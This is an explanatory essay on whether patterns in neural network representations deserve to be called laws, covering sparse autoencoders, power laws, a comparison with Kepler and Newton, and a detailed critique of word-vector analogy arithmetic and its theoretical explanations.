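# General laws of neural network representations: what has been proposed, and what holds up

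## What would count as a law of neural network representations?

A neural network is a computer program built from layers of simple arithmetic. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies and adds them according to numerical settings called weights, and passes a new list to the next layer. These intermediate lists are the network's representations of its input. The weights are set by training on examples rather than by a programmer. Training adjusts them to lower the error on some task, such as predicting the next word of a text, and the representations emerge as a by-product that nobody designs.

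Since the early 2010s, researchers have reported patterns in the representations of trained networks that recur from one network to another. In one of the best known, adding and subtracting the vectors for words seems to work like arithmetic on their meanings. Several of the patterns have simple formulas, and some researchers call them laws, like the laws of physics. Whether they deserve the name is an open question. A pattern could be a general fact about how networks represent things, a formula that happens to fit the networks examined so far, or an artifact of the training data or the method used to measure it.

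### Activations, features and directions

A layer's activations are the numbers it produces for a particular input. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and at each layer it holds one vector, an ordered list of n numbers, for every token. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, a layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a small feed-forward network, which works on each token separately. Both add their output to a running total, the residual stream. Researchers can record the vector at the attention output, the feed-forward output or the residual stream. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded it at all three, in every layer of two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*.

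A vector of n numbers is a point in n-dimensional space. A direction in that space is a vector d of length 1, and the dot product x·d = x₁d₁ + x₂d₂ + … + xₙdₙ measures how far an activation x extends along d.

A feature is a property of the input that the network encodes as a unit, or so researchers suppose: that the text is in French, say, or that the token sits inside a quotation. The "suppose" matters, because nobody has a list of the true features to check against. The obvious guess would give each of the n numbers its own feature. It often fails, since a single number may rise for several unrelated things. Many researchers therefore look for features in directions that cut across the coordinates, and picture an activation as a sum:

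$$x \approx a_1 d_1 + a_2 d_2 + a_3 d_3 + \dots$$

Here dᵢ is the direction of feature i and aᵢ is its strength in this input. To read off feature 1, we take the dot product of x with d₁, which gives a₁ + a₂(d₁·d₂) + a₃(d₁·d₃) and so on. If the directions are at right angles, every term after the first is zero. If they overlap, the extra terms are an error called interference. For example, if d₁·d₂ = 0.1, a second feature of strength 5 adds 0.5 to the reading of the first. But overlap also makes room for more than n features in n dimensions, an arrangement called superposition.

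### How a sparse autoencoder works

We can observe x, but not the strengths or directions on the right-hand side. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) treats finding them as a problem in sparse dictionary learning, an older technique that looks for a set of vectors such that each data point is a sum of only a few of them. It uses a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small separate network trained on activations recorded from the language model.

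The SAE has two halves. The encoder turns an activation x, with its n numbers, into a much longer list of m numbers:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x + b_{\mathrm{enc}})$$

W_enc is a matrix of weights, b_enc is a vector of offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Each of the m units is a latent. The decoder then tries to rebuild the activation from the latents:

$$\hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

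Each column of W_dec is a direction in activation space, and the decoder adds these columns together, each in proportion to the value of its latent. So the output has the same form as the sum above, with the latents as estimated strengths and the columns as estimated directions. The full set of columns is the dictionary. Training adjusts all these weights to lower the loss

$$L(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x) \rVert_1$$

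The first term, the reconstruction loss, is the squared distance between the activation and its copy. The second is the sum of the latents' values times a constant λ, which the researcher picks, and it pushes the SAE to leave most latents at zero. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) points out that without this second term, an encoder with more latents than the activation has dimensions could simply memorise its input.

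The penalty in this formula grows with the strength of the active latents as well as their number, while newer designs control the number directly. He and colleagues give each latent a learned threshold, below which it outputs zero, and penalise the count of active latents. They trained dictionaries of roughly 16,000 and 65,000 latents, with a target of 80 or 160 active per token. Clavié, Lee and colleagues (2026) fix the count in *Latent Terms*. Their SAE, trained on document-search models, has 32,768 latents and keeps 16 active for each token, about one in two thousand.

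An SAE's training loss doesn't measure whether its latents are meaningful. A latent may match a real feature, a fragment of one, or a blend of several, and which of these it matches can change with the size of the dictionary. On the outputs of attention layers, He and colleagues found that their larger dictionary was less stable than the smaller one at preserving the language model's performance, with the same number of active latents. They suggest that the larger dictionary splits stable features into finer and less consistent pieces. So a researcher who finds a law in the behaviour of latents still has to show whether it describes the language model or the SAE.

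### Power laws and Zipf's law

Many of the proposed laws are power laws, in which one quantity varies as a fixed power of another:

$$y = c\,x^{-a}$$

Doubling x multiplies y by the same factor, 2 to the power of minus a, wherever one starts. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

$$\log y = \log c - a \log x$$

which is the equation of a straight line. If both axes of a graph are logarithmic, a power law therefore appears as a straight line, with slope −a and a height that depends on c.

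The exponent can also be positive, as in Johannes Kepler's rule that a planet's period grows as the 3/2 power of its mean distance from the Sun. In Kepler's figures, Jupiter is 5.20 times as far from the Sun as Earth and takes 11.86 times as long to orbit it. The logarithm of 11.86 divided by the logarithm of 5.20 is 1.50. Saturn, at 9.51 times Earth's distance and 29.46 times its period, also gives 1.50.

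Zipf's law is the best-known power law in language. In a large text, the frequency of the r-th most common word is roughly C/r, where C is a constant. The second most common word appears about half as often as the first, and the hundredth about a hundredth as often, so a log-log plot of frequency against rank has a slope of about −1.

A straight line on a log-log graph is weaker evidence for a power law than it looks. Logarithmic axes make errors look small. If each division is a factor of ten, a value 50 per cent too high sits less than a fifth of a division above the line. Other heavy-tailed distributions, in which extreme values are far more common than in an exponential distribution, can also look nearly straight over a limited range, and telling them apart from a power law requires a statistical comparison.

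### Kepler's rules and Newton's derivation

Kepler's work also shows how different the claims called laws can be. Between 1609 and 1619 he published three rules: planets move in ellipses with the Sun at one focus, the line from the Sun to a planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times, and a planet's orbital period is proportional to the 3/2 power of its mean distance from the Sun.

Taken alone, Kepler's laws are empirical regularities, formulas that summarise measurements without explaining them. They improved predictions of planetary positions by one to two orders of magnitude, according to *Kepler's Planetary System and the Rudolphine Tables* (2014), the notes for a university course on science before Newton. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) list Kepler's laws first among physical laws that were empirical regularities before they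 were explained, and they expect the science of neural networks to develop the same way.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Newton's Philosophiae Naturalis Principia Mathematica* disputes the usual story that Newton explained laws astronomers had already accepted. Newton knew of seven methods for calculating orbits, all about equally accurate, and only two used the area rule, so a close fit had not settled which formula was right. Even the ellipse was hard to establish, since the orbit of Mars is only 0.4 per cent narrower than it is long.

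Kepler also explained the regularity with a model, meaning a set of assumptions from which it follows. In the model, the rotating Sun gives off something like a magnetic vortex, which pushes the planets around and weakens in proportion to distance. A planet's period grows with the length of its path and with its density, and shrinks as the push gets stronger. Path length is proportional to distance R and the push to 1/R, so the period is proportional to R² times density. To get the observed R to the power 3/2, Kepler needed the planets' densities to fall off as one over the square root of R. He had no independent evidence that they do, and in fact Mercury is slightly less dense than the Earth, although it is closer to the Sun. The model gives the right exponent only because of this assumption about density. An explanation can therefore be much less well supported than the regularity it explains.

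What Newton published in 1687 was a derivation from basic rules that also apply to everything else that moves. In modern notation, for a circular orbit of radius R and period T round a Sun of mass M, the planet's speed is 2πR/T, and gravity has to supply its acceleration towards the centre:

$$\frac{(2\pi R/T)^2}{R} = \frac{GM}{R^2} \quad\Rightarrow\quad T^2 = \frac{4\pi^2}{GM}\,R^3$$

The exponent 3/2 now follows from the inverse-square force, and the constant depends on the Sun's mass. Newton also showed that the area rule holds under any force directed at a fixed centre, while the ellipse comes from the inverse-square force in particular, so we know which assumption each rule depends on.

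The derivation also shows where Kepler's rules are inexact. A planet pulls on the Sun too, so M should be the sum of the two masses. Jupiter has about a thousandth of the Sun's mass, so R³/T² should be about 0.1 per cent higher for Jupiter than for the Earth, and in modern measurements it is. The planets also pull on one another, so, as Newton wrote, "each time a planet revolves it traces a fresh orbit".

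For a neural network, the basic rules are the architecture, the training data, the loss and the update rule that changes the weights. Simon and colleagues stress that researchers can see all four directly, an advantage Newton lacked. Still, few laws have been derived from these rules. Simon and colleagues count the power laws that relate a network's loss to its size, data and computing budget among the field's best-established regularities, but they know of no theory that can reliably predict the exponents in advance across realistic cases.

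Neural collapse has got further. When researchers train a network to classify inputs, the final hidden layer's activations for each class cluster tightly around their average, and the class averages end up equally far apart. With three classes, they form an equilateral triangle. Theorists later showed that this arrangement minimises the training objective if the loss is cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification, and a weak penalty keeps the weights small. This is a model in the sense above, and its assumptions can be checked.

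### Five tests

The course notes on Kepler list questions that an astronomer in 1630 should have asked before treating Kepler's rules as laws. The same questions apply to neural networks with little change, and they fit well with what Simon and colleagues require of a theory.

A law has to hold beyond the cases that suggested it. "All the coins in my pocket are silver" may be true, but it isn't a law, because it gives no reason to think that a penny would turn silver if I put it there. Kepler worked from six planets over a short stretch of time, and a claim about representations may rest on one family of language models or a single layer. A law can have limits if they are stated. Boyle's law, that the pressure of a gas times its volume stays constant, is still a law even though it fails at extreme pressures.

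*A law should have few free parameters*, because a formula with enough adjustable constants will fit almost anything. A power law that needs a new exponent for every layer is a much weaker claim than Kepler's third law, which covers all the planets with one exponent and one constant. The choice of what to plot is another, less obvious freedom. Simon and colleagues caution that most large-scale statistics of networks follow no simple law, or appear not to until they are plotted against the right quantity. A researcher who tries many quantities can expect a few to look lawful by chance.

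*Prediction of new cases.* One correct prediction of a new case may not be enough to establish a law. The course notes cite the Titius–Bode law as an example of numerical happenstance. This eighteenth-century rule gives the distance from the Sun of each planet beyond Mercury as 0.4 plus 0.3 times a power of two, where the Earth's distance is 1. It predicted 19.6 for Uranus, which was later found at 19.2, but it predicted 38.8 for Neptune, which was found at 30.1. Kepler's third law held for both planets.

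*Survival under better measurement.* In Kepler's data, R³/T² varied by almost 3 per cent across the six planets. In modern data it varies by little more than 0.1 per cent, and Newton's theory explains the remaining variation. A regularity that reflects something real should become more exact as instruments improve, while an artefact should weaken or change. With SAEs, it isn't always clear which instrument is better. When He and colleagues allowed more latents to be active, the share of the activations' variance that the SAE reproduced hardly changed, but the language model generally performed better when run on the reconstructed activations.

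The hardest test is *derivability*: whether the regularity follows from the architecture, data, loss and update rule, or at least from a model whose assumptions someone has checked independently. Failing this test does not refute a claim, since astronomers used Kepler's laws successfully for decades before Newton derived them. But without a derivation, we have no account of where the regularity should break down.

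### The candidates

| Candidate | What it claims |
|---|---|
| Word-vector arithmetic | Differences between word vectors encode relations, so that king − man + woman lands near queen |
| Linear representation hypothesis | Features correspond to directions in activation space, and their contributions add |
| Superposition | Networks store more features than they have dimensions, in overlapping directions |
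| Power-law feature frequencies | How often a feature is active falls as a fixed power of its frequency rank |
| Dictionary scaling laws | An SAE's error falls as a power of the number of latents |
| Superposition and loss | Larger language models have lower loss because their wider activations reduce interference |
| Universality | Different networks learn the same features |
| Renormalization group analogy | Successive layers discard fine detail in the way that physicists average it out to describe a system at larger scales |

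## Does arithmetic on word vectors really solve analogies?

The first candidate concerns word vectors, also called embeddings, which are lists of a few hundred numbers that each represent one word. In the older systems that use them, each word has one fixed vector, whereas a language model's activations for a word change with the surrounding sentence. A small network learns the vectors by predicting words from their neighbours in a large body of text, so words that occur in similar contexts end up with similar vectors. The network is not given labels for gender, grammar or geography.

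### The 2013 result

In 2013 Tomas Mikolov, Wen-tau Yih and Geoffrey Zweig reported that the vector for king, minus the vector for man, plus the vector for woman, is closest to the vector for queen. Their vectors came from a recurrent network, a language model that processes text one word at a time. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013) then introduced two ways to train word vectors with much less computation, and a large test of how well the vectors solve analogies. Skip-gram, the more accurate of the two methods overall, predicts the words up to ten places on either side of a given word.

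The claim is about offsets. An offset is the difference between two word vectors, such as woman − man. If the offset from man to woman is about the same as the offset from king to queen, the four points form a parallelogram, and adding woman − man to king should lead to queen. For a question of the form "a is to a* as b is to what?", the program computes b + a* − a and picks the word x whose vector has the highest cosine with the result:

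$$\text{answer} = \arg\max_{x}\ \cos(x,\ b + a^* - a)$$

The cosine of two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. In *Linguistic Regularities in Sparse and Explicit Word Representations*, Levy and Goldberg (2014) gave the name 3CosAdd to the analogy rule that uses this cosine.

The test, now known as the Google analogy test set, has 8,869 questions on meaning (capitals, currencies, family words) and 10,675 on grammar (plurals, tenses, comparatives). Mikolov and colleagues wrote lists of word pairs by hand and combined the pairs into questions. A list of 68 American cities and their states, for instance, gave about 2,500 questions. An answer is correct only if it is exactly the expected word, so synonyms are marked wrong and a random guess is almost never right. Vectors from the recurrent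 network scored 24.6 per cent. The best skip-gram vectors, which had 1,000 numbers per word and were trained on six billion words of Google News, scored 65.6 per cent, with almost equal accuracy on meaning and grammar. Accuracy rose by about ten points when the researchers averaged the offsets of ten example pairs instead of using one.

Some of the errors they printed are odd. Word arithmetic completed "big is to bigger as small is to" with "larger", and "copper is to Cu as uranium is to" with "plutonium". The answers are closely related to "small" and "uranium", but the relation is wrong.

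### The excluded words

Levy and Goldberg showed why such errors happen. When all word vectors have length 1, 3CosAdd picks the same word as a sum of three similarities:

$$\cos(x, b) - \cos(x, a) + \cos(x, a^*)$$

So the winning word is similar to b and a*, and unlike a. In one worked example, "London (a) is to England (a*) as Baghdad (b) is to what?", the vectors list how strongly each word is associated with each neighbouring word. The right answer, Iraq, scores 0.206 for its similarity to Baghdad, minus 0.038 for London, plus 0.049 for England, a total of 0.217. Mosul, another Iraqi city, wins with 0.244 − 0.031 + 0.031 = 0.244. Iraq is more like England than Mosul is, since both are countries, but that difference is tiny compared with the similarity to Baghdad. Skip-gram vectors give the same wrong answer.

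But Baghdad itself would score higher than Iraq or Mosul. Its cosine with itself is 1, so if its similarities to England and London are as small as theirs, its score is about 1, four times as high as either. The program doesn't return Baghdad because it excludes all three question words from the possible answers. Levy and Goldberg include this exclusion in their definition of the vocabulary, while Mikolov and colleagues mention it in brackets.

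In *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, Linzen (2016) ran the Google analogy questions on skip-gram vectors without excluding the words in the question. The word nearest to b + a* − a was b in 93 per cent of cases and a* in another 5 per cent. By that pattern, the word nearest to king − man + woman is king, and queen is second at best. Linzen grants that a sensible person would also rule out the words in the question, but he objects that if the solver has this knowledge built in, we can't credit its success to the geometry of the vectors.

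Excluding the question words can also make the right answer impossible to return. If snow is to white as sugar is to what, the answer is white, which the rule forbids. The same problem affects analogies that researchers have offered as evidence of gender bias in word vectors, such as "man is to computer programmer as woman is to homemaker". Under this rule, the method can never return "man is to doctor as woman is to doctor", which is the subtitle of *Fair Is Better than Sensational*, a critique of these examples by Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot.

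### How much of the score needs an offset?

If b is excluded as an answer, the most likely answer is a close neighbour of b, which is correct for many questions. Linzen therefore compared 3CosAdd with simpler rules that leave out part or all of the offset. Returning the nearest neighbour of b, without using the example pair, was right 70 per cent of the time on plurals. Subtracting the offset instead of adding it still gave 45 per cent on plurals. Over all 14 relations, 3CosAdd averaged 60 per cent, the nearest neighbour of b about 24 per cent, and a rule that adds a* to b without subtracting a about 31 per cent. The offset does contribute something, and the simple rules did badly on superlatives (easy to easiest). But the 60 per cent score greatly overstates the evidence for offsets.

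The average score can also rank sets of vectors in the wrong order. Linzen's vectors trained with a window of two words on either side had the lowest average, 53 per cent. But the simple rules reached only 11 or 12 per cent on them, so these vectors gave the strongest evidence for consistent offsets.

Linzen also reversed the questions. If the step from Chicago to Illinois is a fixed offset, the step from Illinois to Chicago is the same offset with its sign flipped, and accuracy should not change. It fell by 11 points on average. For cities and states it fell from 69 to 17 per cent, which is understandable, since a state has many cities and one offset can't reach all of them. But each country has only one capital, and accuracy for well-known capitals still fell from 90 to 53 per cent. Across relations, the changes in accuracy correlated at 0.72 with those for the rule that only looks up the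 nearest neighbour.

The neighbourhood effect is easy to reproduce. In Rasa's *Failing Word Analogies*, a teaching page from a software company, the words nearest to king − slow + fast are king, kings and queen, in that order.

Levy and Goldberg tried the opposite approach, ignoring neighbourhoods and looking for the word x whose offset from b is most nearly parallel to a* − a. Accuracy on the Google questions fell from 62.7 to 14.5 per cent, although this method should work well if relations are constant directions. They explain that for man, woman and king, such a search tends to find something feminine but not royal. On another test, where the program only had to rank a few dozen related word pairs, direction alone scored 44.8 per cent, against 38.5 per cent for 3CosAdd. So offset directions carry some information about the relation, but not enough to pick one word out of a whole vocabulary.

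### Which relations succeed

The Google questions cover a narrow and rather easy set of relations. Rogers, Drozd and Li (2017), in *The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors*, used the Bigger Analogy Test Set, or BATS, which has about 98,000 questions on 40 relations. Ten are inflections (student, students), ten are derivations, which form new words (home, homeless), ten are encyclopedic (Athens, Greece) and ten are lexicographic, such as synonyms and antonyms. With GloVe vectors, another widely used kind, 3CosAdd was right on about 59 per cent of inflections, 26 per cent of encyclopedic questions and 8 per cent of derivations. (The paper prints these as 0.59%, 0.26% and 0.08%, evidently fractions.)

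Rogers and colleagues explain much of this by distance. 3CosAdd became less accurate as the three question words and the answer moved farther apart. In nearly 40 per cent of the questions it answered correctly, the right answer was among the ten words closest to b. Student and students are close because they appear in similar sentences, while happy and happiness are farther apart because they are different parts of speech and appear in different sentences. A word takes part in hundreds of relations, so no set of vectors can make all its related words its nearest neighbours.

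Distance is only part of the explanation. Rogers and colleagues tested the analogy from *marry* to *remarry* with ten different example pairs, such as *apply* and *reapply*. The distance from *marry* to *remarry* was the same each time, but only *apply* and *reapply* produced the right answer. *Tell* and *retell* gave "betrothed", *engage* and *reengage* gave "eloped", and *appear* and *reappear* gave "marries". The offset for "do again" therefore differs from verb to verb, even though the words are all formed by adding "re-".

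The vectors can still contain the information when the arithmetic fails. A method called LRCos trains a classifier on examples of the target class, such as words for women, and then picks the word closest to king that belongs to the class. It was far more accurate than 3CosAdd and did just as well when the question words were allowed as answers, although its accuracy also fell with distance. *Discovering linguistic (ir)regularities in word embeddings through max-margin separating hyperplanes* (2020) similarly claims that offsets encode the relations, however diverse they look, and that a suitable method can recover them.

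### Splitting the score

Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, separated the question of whether 3CosAdd is a good test from the question of whether the regularity exists. Let b* be the right answer, let oₐ = a* − a be the offset of the example pair, and let o_b = b* − b be the offset that leads to the right answer. Leaving vector lengths aside, the score of the right answer is

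$$(b + o_a)\cdot b^* = b\cdot b^* + o_a\cdot o_b + o_a\cdot b$$

The product b·b* is large when the answer is close to the starting word, as Paris is to France. Only oₐ·o_b tests the claimed law, because it measures whether the two offsets are parallel. The product oₐ·b doesn't depend on the answer. In skip-gram vectors from Google News, b·b* was by far the largest of the three. The offset term, oₐ·o_b, was almost always smaller, but it was positive for every relation.

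The same algebra explains Linzen's 93 per cent. With vectors of length 1, the right answer beats the starting word b only if

$$o_a\cdot o_b > 1 - \cos(b, b^*)$$

The right-hand side equals half the squared length of o_b. So if the two offsets are equally long, the cosine between them must exceed 0.5, which means they must point within 60 degrees of each other. Fournier and colleagues found an average cosine of 0.30 for inflections and lower for every other type of relation, so on average the offsets don't point in similar enough directions. Rogers and colleagues had suggested that the offsets are too short to move the vector away from b. Fournier and colleagues reject this explanation because the offsets are about as long as the word vectors.

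Offsets between word vectors would be somewhat parallel even if the vectors encoded no relation between individual words. Countries occupy one region of the space and capitals another, so the offset from any country to any capital points roughly the same way, even the one from France to Beijing. Fournier and colleagues found that, for encyclopedic relations, the average cosine between offsets was 0.198 with the true pairs and 0.170 after they shuffled the answers within each relation.

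Their own measure, the pairing consistency score, corrects for this. It gives the probability that two offsets from true pairs are more parallel than two offsets from shuffled pairs, averaged over 50 shuffles, so 0.5 is chance. The Google News vectors gave these results:

| Relation type | 3CosAdd accuracy | Accuracy with question words allowed | Average cosine between offsets | Pairing consistency |
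|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflections | 68.6% | 9.9% | 0.295 | 0.851 |
| Derivations | 15.8% | 0.5% | 0.156 | 0.679 |
| Encyclopedic | 19.8% | 20.3% | 0.198 | 0.559 |
| Lexicographic | 6.3% | 0.6% | 0.031 | 0.539 |

Accuracy on encyclopedic questions doesn't drop when the question's own words are allowed as answers, probably because one of those words is sometimes the right answer, as with snow and sugar, which are both white. Encyclopedic questions score higher than derivational ones on 3CosAdd but lower on the pairing score. Fournier and colleagues think the encyclopedic accuracy comes largely from whole categories of words lying in separate regions.

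Word vector offsets have some regularity, but much less than the parallelogram suggests. In all six sets of vectors that Fournier and colleagues tested, offsets for the same grammatical change are aligned well beyond chance. For capitals, colours, synonyms and opposites, the tendency is slight. A law covering meaning in general would have to predict which relations have a consistent offset, and the 2013 claim doesn't. Any derivation of the parallelogram from word statistics also has to reproduce this difference between relations.

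### Analogies and current language models

Transformer language models also start with a fixed vector for each token, before any layer has processed it. Fournier and colleagues tested these vectors in two early models, Google's BERT and OpenAI's GPT-2. The GPT-2 vectors scored 0.65 for pairing consistency on inflections and 0.73 on derivations, but about 0.51 on both kinds of semantic relation, hardly better than shuffled pairs. Other experiments are needed to test whether activations in later layers represent concepts as directions.

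The old question sets have lost much of their value as a test of reasoning. In *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning*, Petersen, Stevenson and van der Plas (2025) still count the Google set and BATS as probably the best-known English benchmarks for analogy, but say that most of the questions concern word forms and are trivially easy. Anyone who sees "try, trying" can turn the made-up verb "zoop" into "zooping" without knowing what it means. Psychologists usually reserve the word analogy for cases where the relations match but the things being related differ, as when an electron orbits a nucleus the way a planet orbits the sun. 3CosAdd works best in nearly the opposite case, when the vectors for all four words are already close together.

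Newer tests ask a system to choose from a list of answers or produce its own. Some use strings of letters, such as asking what lmn becomes if abc becomes abd. Others need specialist knowledge, such as which gene a drug is paired with. A correct answer isn't evidence of a constant offset, since a model could reach it in many other ways. These tests are also harder to grade. The letter puzzle, for example, has two defensible answers, lmo if the rule is to advance the last letter and lmd if the rule is to replace it with d.

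## Why do word vectors form parallelograms?

Skip-gram learns only from which words appear near each other. If its vectors form even rough parallelograms, the cause must be in these co-occurrence counts or in how training compresses them. Theorists first asked what the vectors encode.

### What skip-gram compresses

Let P(i) be the share of the text made up of word i, and P(i,j) the probability that a randomly drawn pair of nearby words consists of i and j. Pointwise mutual information, or PMI, compares how often two words occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

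$$\mathrm{PMI}(i,j) = \log \frac{P(i,j)}{P(i)\,P(j)}$$

If i and j each make up one word in a thousand, we would expect them to form one in a million word pairs by chance. If they form eight in a million in the text, their PMI is log 8, about 2.1. Words that occur independently of each other have a PMI of zero, and a pair that never occurs has a PMI of minus infinity.

Skip-gram, in its usual form in the word2vec software, gives each word two vectors, w for when it is the centre word and c for when it is a neighbour. Training mixes each real pair from the text with k random pairs, and the network estimates the odds that a pair is real as e to the power w·c. The best estimate is the actual ratio of real to random pairs, which is P(i,j) to k·P(i)P(j). Taking logarithms gives the result that Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, published in 2014:

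$$w_i \cdot c_j = \mathrm{PMI}(i,j) - \log k$$

So skip-gram factorises a matrix. It approximates a huge square table of PMI values, shifted by a constant, with dot products between the rows of two much smaller tables.

The equation is exact only if the vectors contain enough numbers for every dot product to take its best value independently. With a vocabulary of 189,533 words and one random pair per real pair, Levy and Goldberg's training ended 31 per cent away from the best possible value of its objective when each vector had 100 numbers, and 7 per cent away when each had 1,000.

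The result therefore doesn't determine which compressed version of the table training produces. Levy and Goldberg used singular value decomposition to compress a version of the table without negative values. This method finds the approximation with the smallest squared error. The resulting vectors did at least as well as skip-gram's on word similarity but worse on analogies. Levy and Goldberg suspected that skip-gram does better on analogies because it gives frequent pairs more weight.

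### From parallelograms to ratios

Even so, the factorisation turns a question about geometry into one about text. Take the dot product of king − queen with the context vector of any word c. The constant log k and the frequency of c cancel, which leaves

$$(\text{king} - \text{queen})\cdot c = \log\frac{P(c \mid \text{king})}{P(c \mid \text{queen})}$$

where P(c | king) is the probability of finding c near king. The offset from queen to king therefore equals the offset from woman to man if, for every word c in the vocabulary,

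$$\frac{P(c \mid \text{king})}{P(c \mid \text{queen})} = \frac{P(c \mid \text{man})}{P(c \mid \text{woman})}$$

For king, queen, man and woman to form a parallelogram, a word like "he" that is five times as common near king as near queen must also be five times as common near man as near woman. The GloVe paper had conjectured this link. *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies* (Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst, 2018) proved that the vectors form a parallelogram if and only if the ratios are equal, provided that the word vectors reproduce the PMI table exactly and the context vectors span the whole space. The proof doesn't explain why the ratios would be equal in real text.

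Ethayarajh and colleagues also looked for a condition on the four words of the analogy alone. Opposite sides of a parallelogram are equally long, and the squared distance between x and y is x·x + y·y − 2x·y. Suppose that each word's context vector is its word vector times a constant λ. Then every dot product becomes a PMI value:

$$\lambda \lVert x-y\rVert^2 = \mathrm{PMI}(x,x) + \mathrm{PMI}(y,y) - 2\,\mathrm{PMI}(x,y)$$

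The terms PMI(x,x) and PMI(y,y) depend on how often a word appears near another copy of itself. If that probability is the same number ρ for every word, the right-hand side simplifies to 2 log ρ − csPMI(x,y), where

$$\mathrm{csPMI}(x,y) = \mathrm{PMI}(x,y) + \log P(x,y)$$

is the "co-occurrence shifted" PMI. According to their theorem, an analogy holds exactly over a set of word pairs if and only if three conditions are met: csPMI is the same for every pair, csPMI(x₁,x₂) equals csPMI(y₁,y₂) for any two pairs, and their four words lie in one plane.

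The evidence for this is moderate. Across the 14 relations in the Google test, word arithmetic was less accurate where csPMI varied more from pair to pair (correlation −0.70). Accuracy was 95 per cent for well-known capitals, where csPMI varied least, and 9 per cent for currencies, where it varied most. The median country-currency pair occurs together only 19 times in all of Wikipedia. These accuracy scores exclude the question words as answers, so they have the same flaws as the analogy test. In a direct test of the predicted link between csPMI and squared distance, the correlation across random word pairs was about 0.5.

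Allen and Hospedales (2019), in *Analogies Explained*, objected to the original proof because equal opposite sides don't guarantee a parallelogram in more than two dimensions. If you fold a paper parallelogram along its diagonal, the sides keep their lengths, but the shape is no longer a parallelogram. Ethayarajh and colleagues now require the four word vectors to lie in a plane, but that is still not quite enough. For example, if x₁ = (0, 0), y₁ = (3, 1), x₂ = (1, 1) and y₂ = (4, 0), opposite sides are equal, but the offset y₁ − x₁ is (3, 1) and y₂ − x₂ is (3, −1). So, given the other assumptions, equal csPMI is necessary for a parallelogram but not sufficient.

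The assumption about context vectors is also a problem. If they were exact multiples of the word vectors, the PMI table would be positive semi-definite, like any table of a set of vectors' dot products with one another. Allen and Hospedales point out that PMI tables from typical texts are not positive semi-definite.

Their own explanation uses paraphrase. One set of words paraphrases another if nearby words have almost the same probabilities around both. To test the king analogy, we compare the places where king and woman occur together with the places where queen and man do. Allen and Hospedales prove that queen's vector equals king − man + woman plus an error, whose entry for context word c, before compression, is

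$$\log\frac{P(c \mid \text{queen, man})}{P(c \mid \text{king, woman})} + (\sigma_{kw} - \sigma_{qm}) - (\tau_{kw} - \tau_{qm})$$

The logarithm is the paraphrase error. For king and woman, τ is their PMI with each other, and σ is the same quantity calculated only from places where c is nearby. Both measure how strongly the two words depend on each other, and they cancel if queen and man depend on each other as strongly as king and woman do. In one small corpus, queen had the smallest total error of the possible answers.

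But the equation holds for any four words, though the error is larger if, for example, cabbage replaces queen. It therefore explains analogies only if the errors are small for real analogies, and Ethayarajh and colleagues object that Allen and Hospedales give no systematic evidence that they are. Such evidence would be hard to collect because the paraphrase error depends on how often three particular words occur close together. Allen and Hospedales also assume, without proving it for word2vec, that compression preserves sums of vectors.

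The definition of an analogy also contains much of the conclusion. Allen and Hospedales take "man is to king as woman is to queen" to mean that adding and subtracting the same context words turns man into king and woman into queen. They show that this amounts to {man, queen} paraphrasing {king, woman}, but they don't explain why a language should contain such matching contexts.

### Which compression training finds

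Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, worked out which compressed table training finds, for a close relative of word2vec. They gave each word one vector instead of two, and replaced the loss with a simpler function that closely matches it while the dot products are small. They also chose sampling weights that count errors on all word pairs equally. Apart from constants, the loss is then the squared difference between the table of dot products and a fixed target table:

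$$M^*_{ij} = \frac{P(i,j) - P(i)P(j)}{\tfrac12\left(P(i,j) + P(i)P(j)\right)}$$

The numerator is the excess of real over chance co-occurrence, and the denominator is the average of the two. The general formula also includes word2vec's sampling weights, which cancel in this simple case. For pairs near chance level, M* is almost equal to PMI. For example, a pair twice as common as chance has an M* of 0.67 and a PMI of 0.69. But M* always stays between −2 and 2, so a pair that never occurs together has an M* of −2, while its PMI is minus infinity. A least-squares fit to PMI wastes much of its capacity on such pairs.

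The best compression of M* uses its eigenvectors. An eigenvector gives every word one number, so we can think of it as a pattern across the vocabulary, and its eigenvalue measures how much that pattern contributes to the table. Adding up all the patterns, each weighted by its eigenvalue, restores M* exactly. With d numbers per word, the smallest error comes from keeping the d patterns with the largest eigenvalues λ, which gives word i the vector

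$$w_i = \left(\sqrt{\lambda_1}\,v_1(i),\ \sqrt{\lambda_2}\,v_2(i),\ \dots,\ \sqrt{\lambda_d}\,v_d(i)\right)$$

where v₁(i) is the number that the first eigenvector gives to word i. The whole set of vectors can also be rotated, since that changes no dot product. The formula requires the d eigenvalues to be non-negative, which Karkada and colleagues report is easily satisfied in practice.

Training finds these patterns one at a time, starting with the largest. If the initial vectors are tiny, pattern k grows along an S-shaped curve and approaches full size after a time of about

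$$\tau_k = \frac{1}{\lambda_k}\ln\frac{\lambda_k}{s_k^2}$$

where s_k² is its initial squared size. Stopping early therefore gives much the same vectors as using fewer dimensions.

Karkada and colleagues tested this on two billion tokens of Wikipedia, with a vocabulary of 10,000 words and 200 numbers per word:

| Method | Accuracy on the Google analogies |
|---|---|
| word2vec | 68.0% |
| Simplified word2vec, trained | 65.1% |
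| M*, factorised directly | 66.3% |
| PMI with negative values set to zero, factorised directly | 50.6% |
| PMI, factorised directly | 8.4% |

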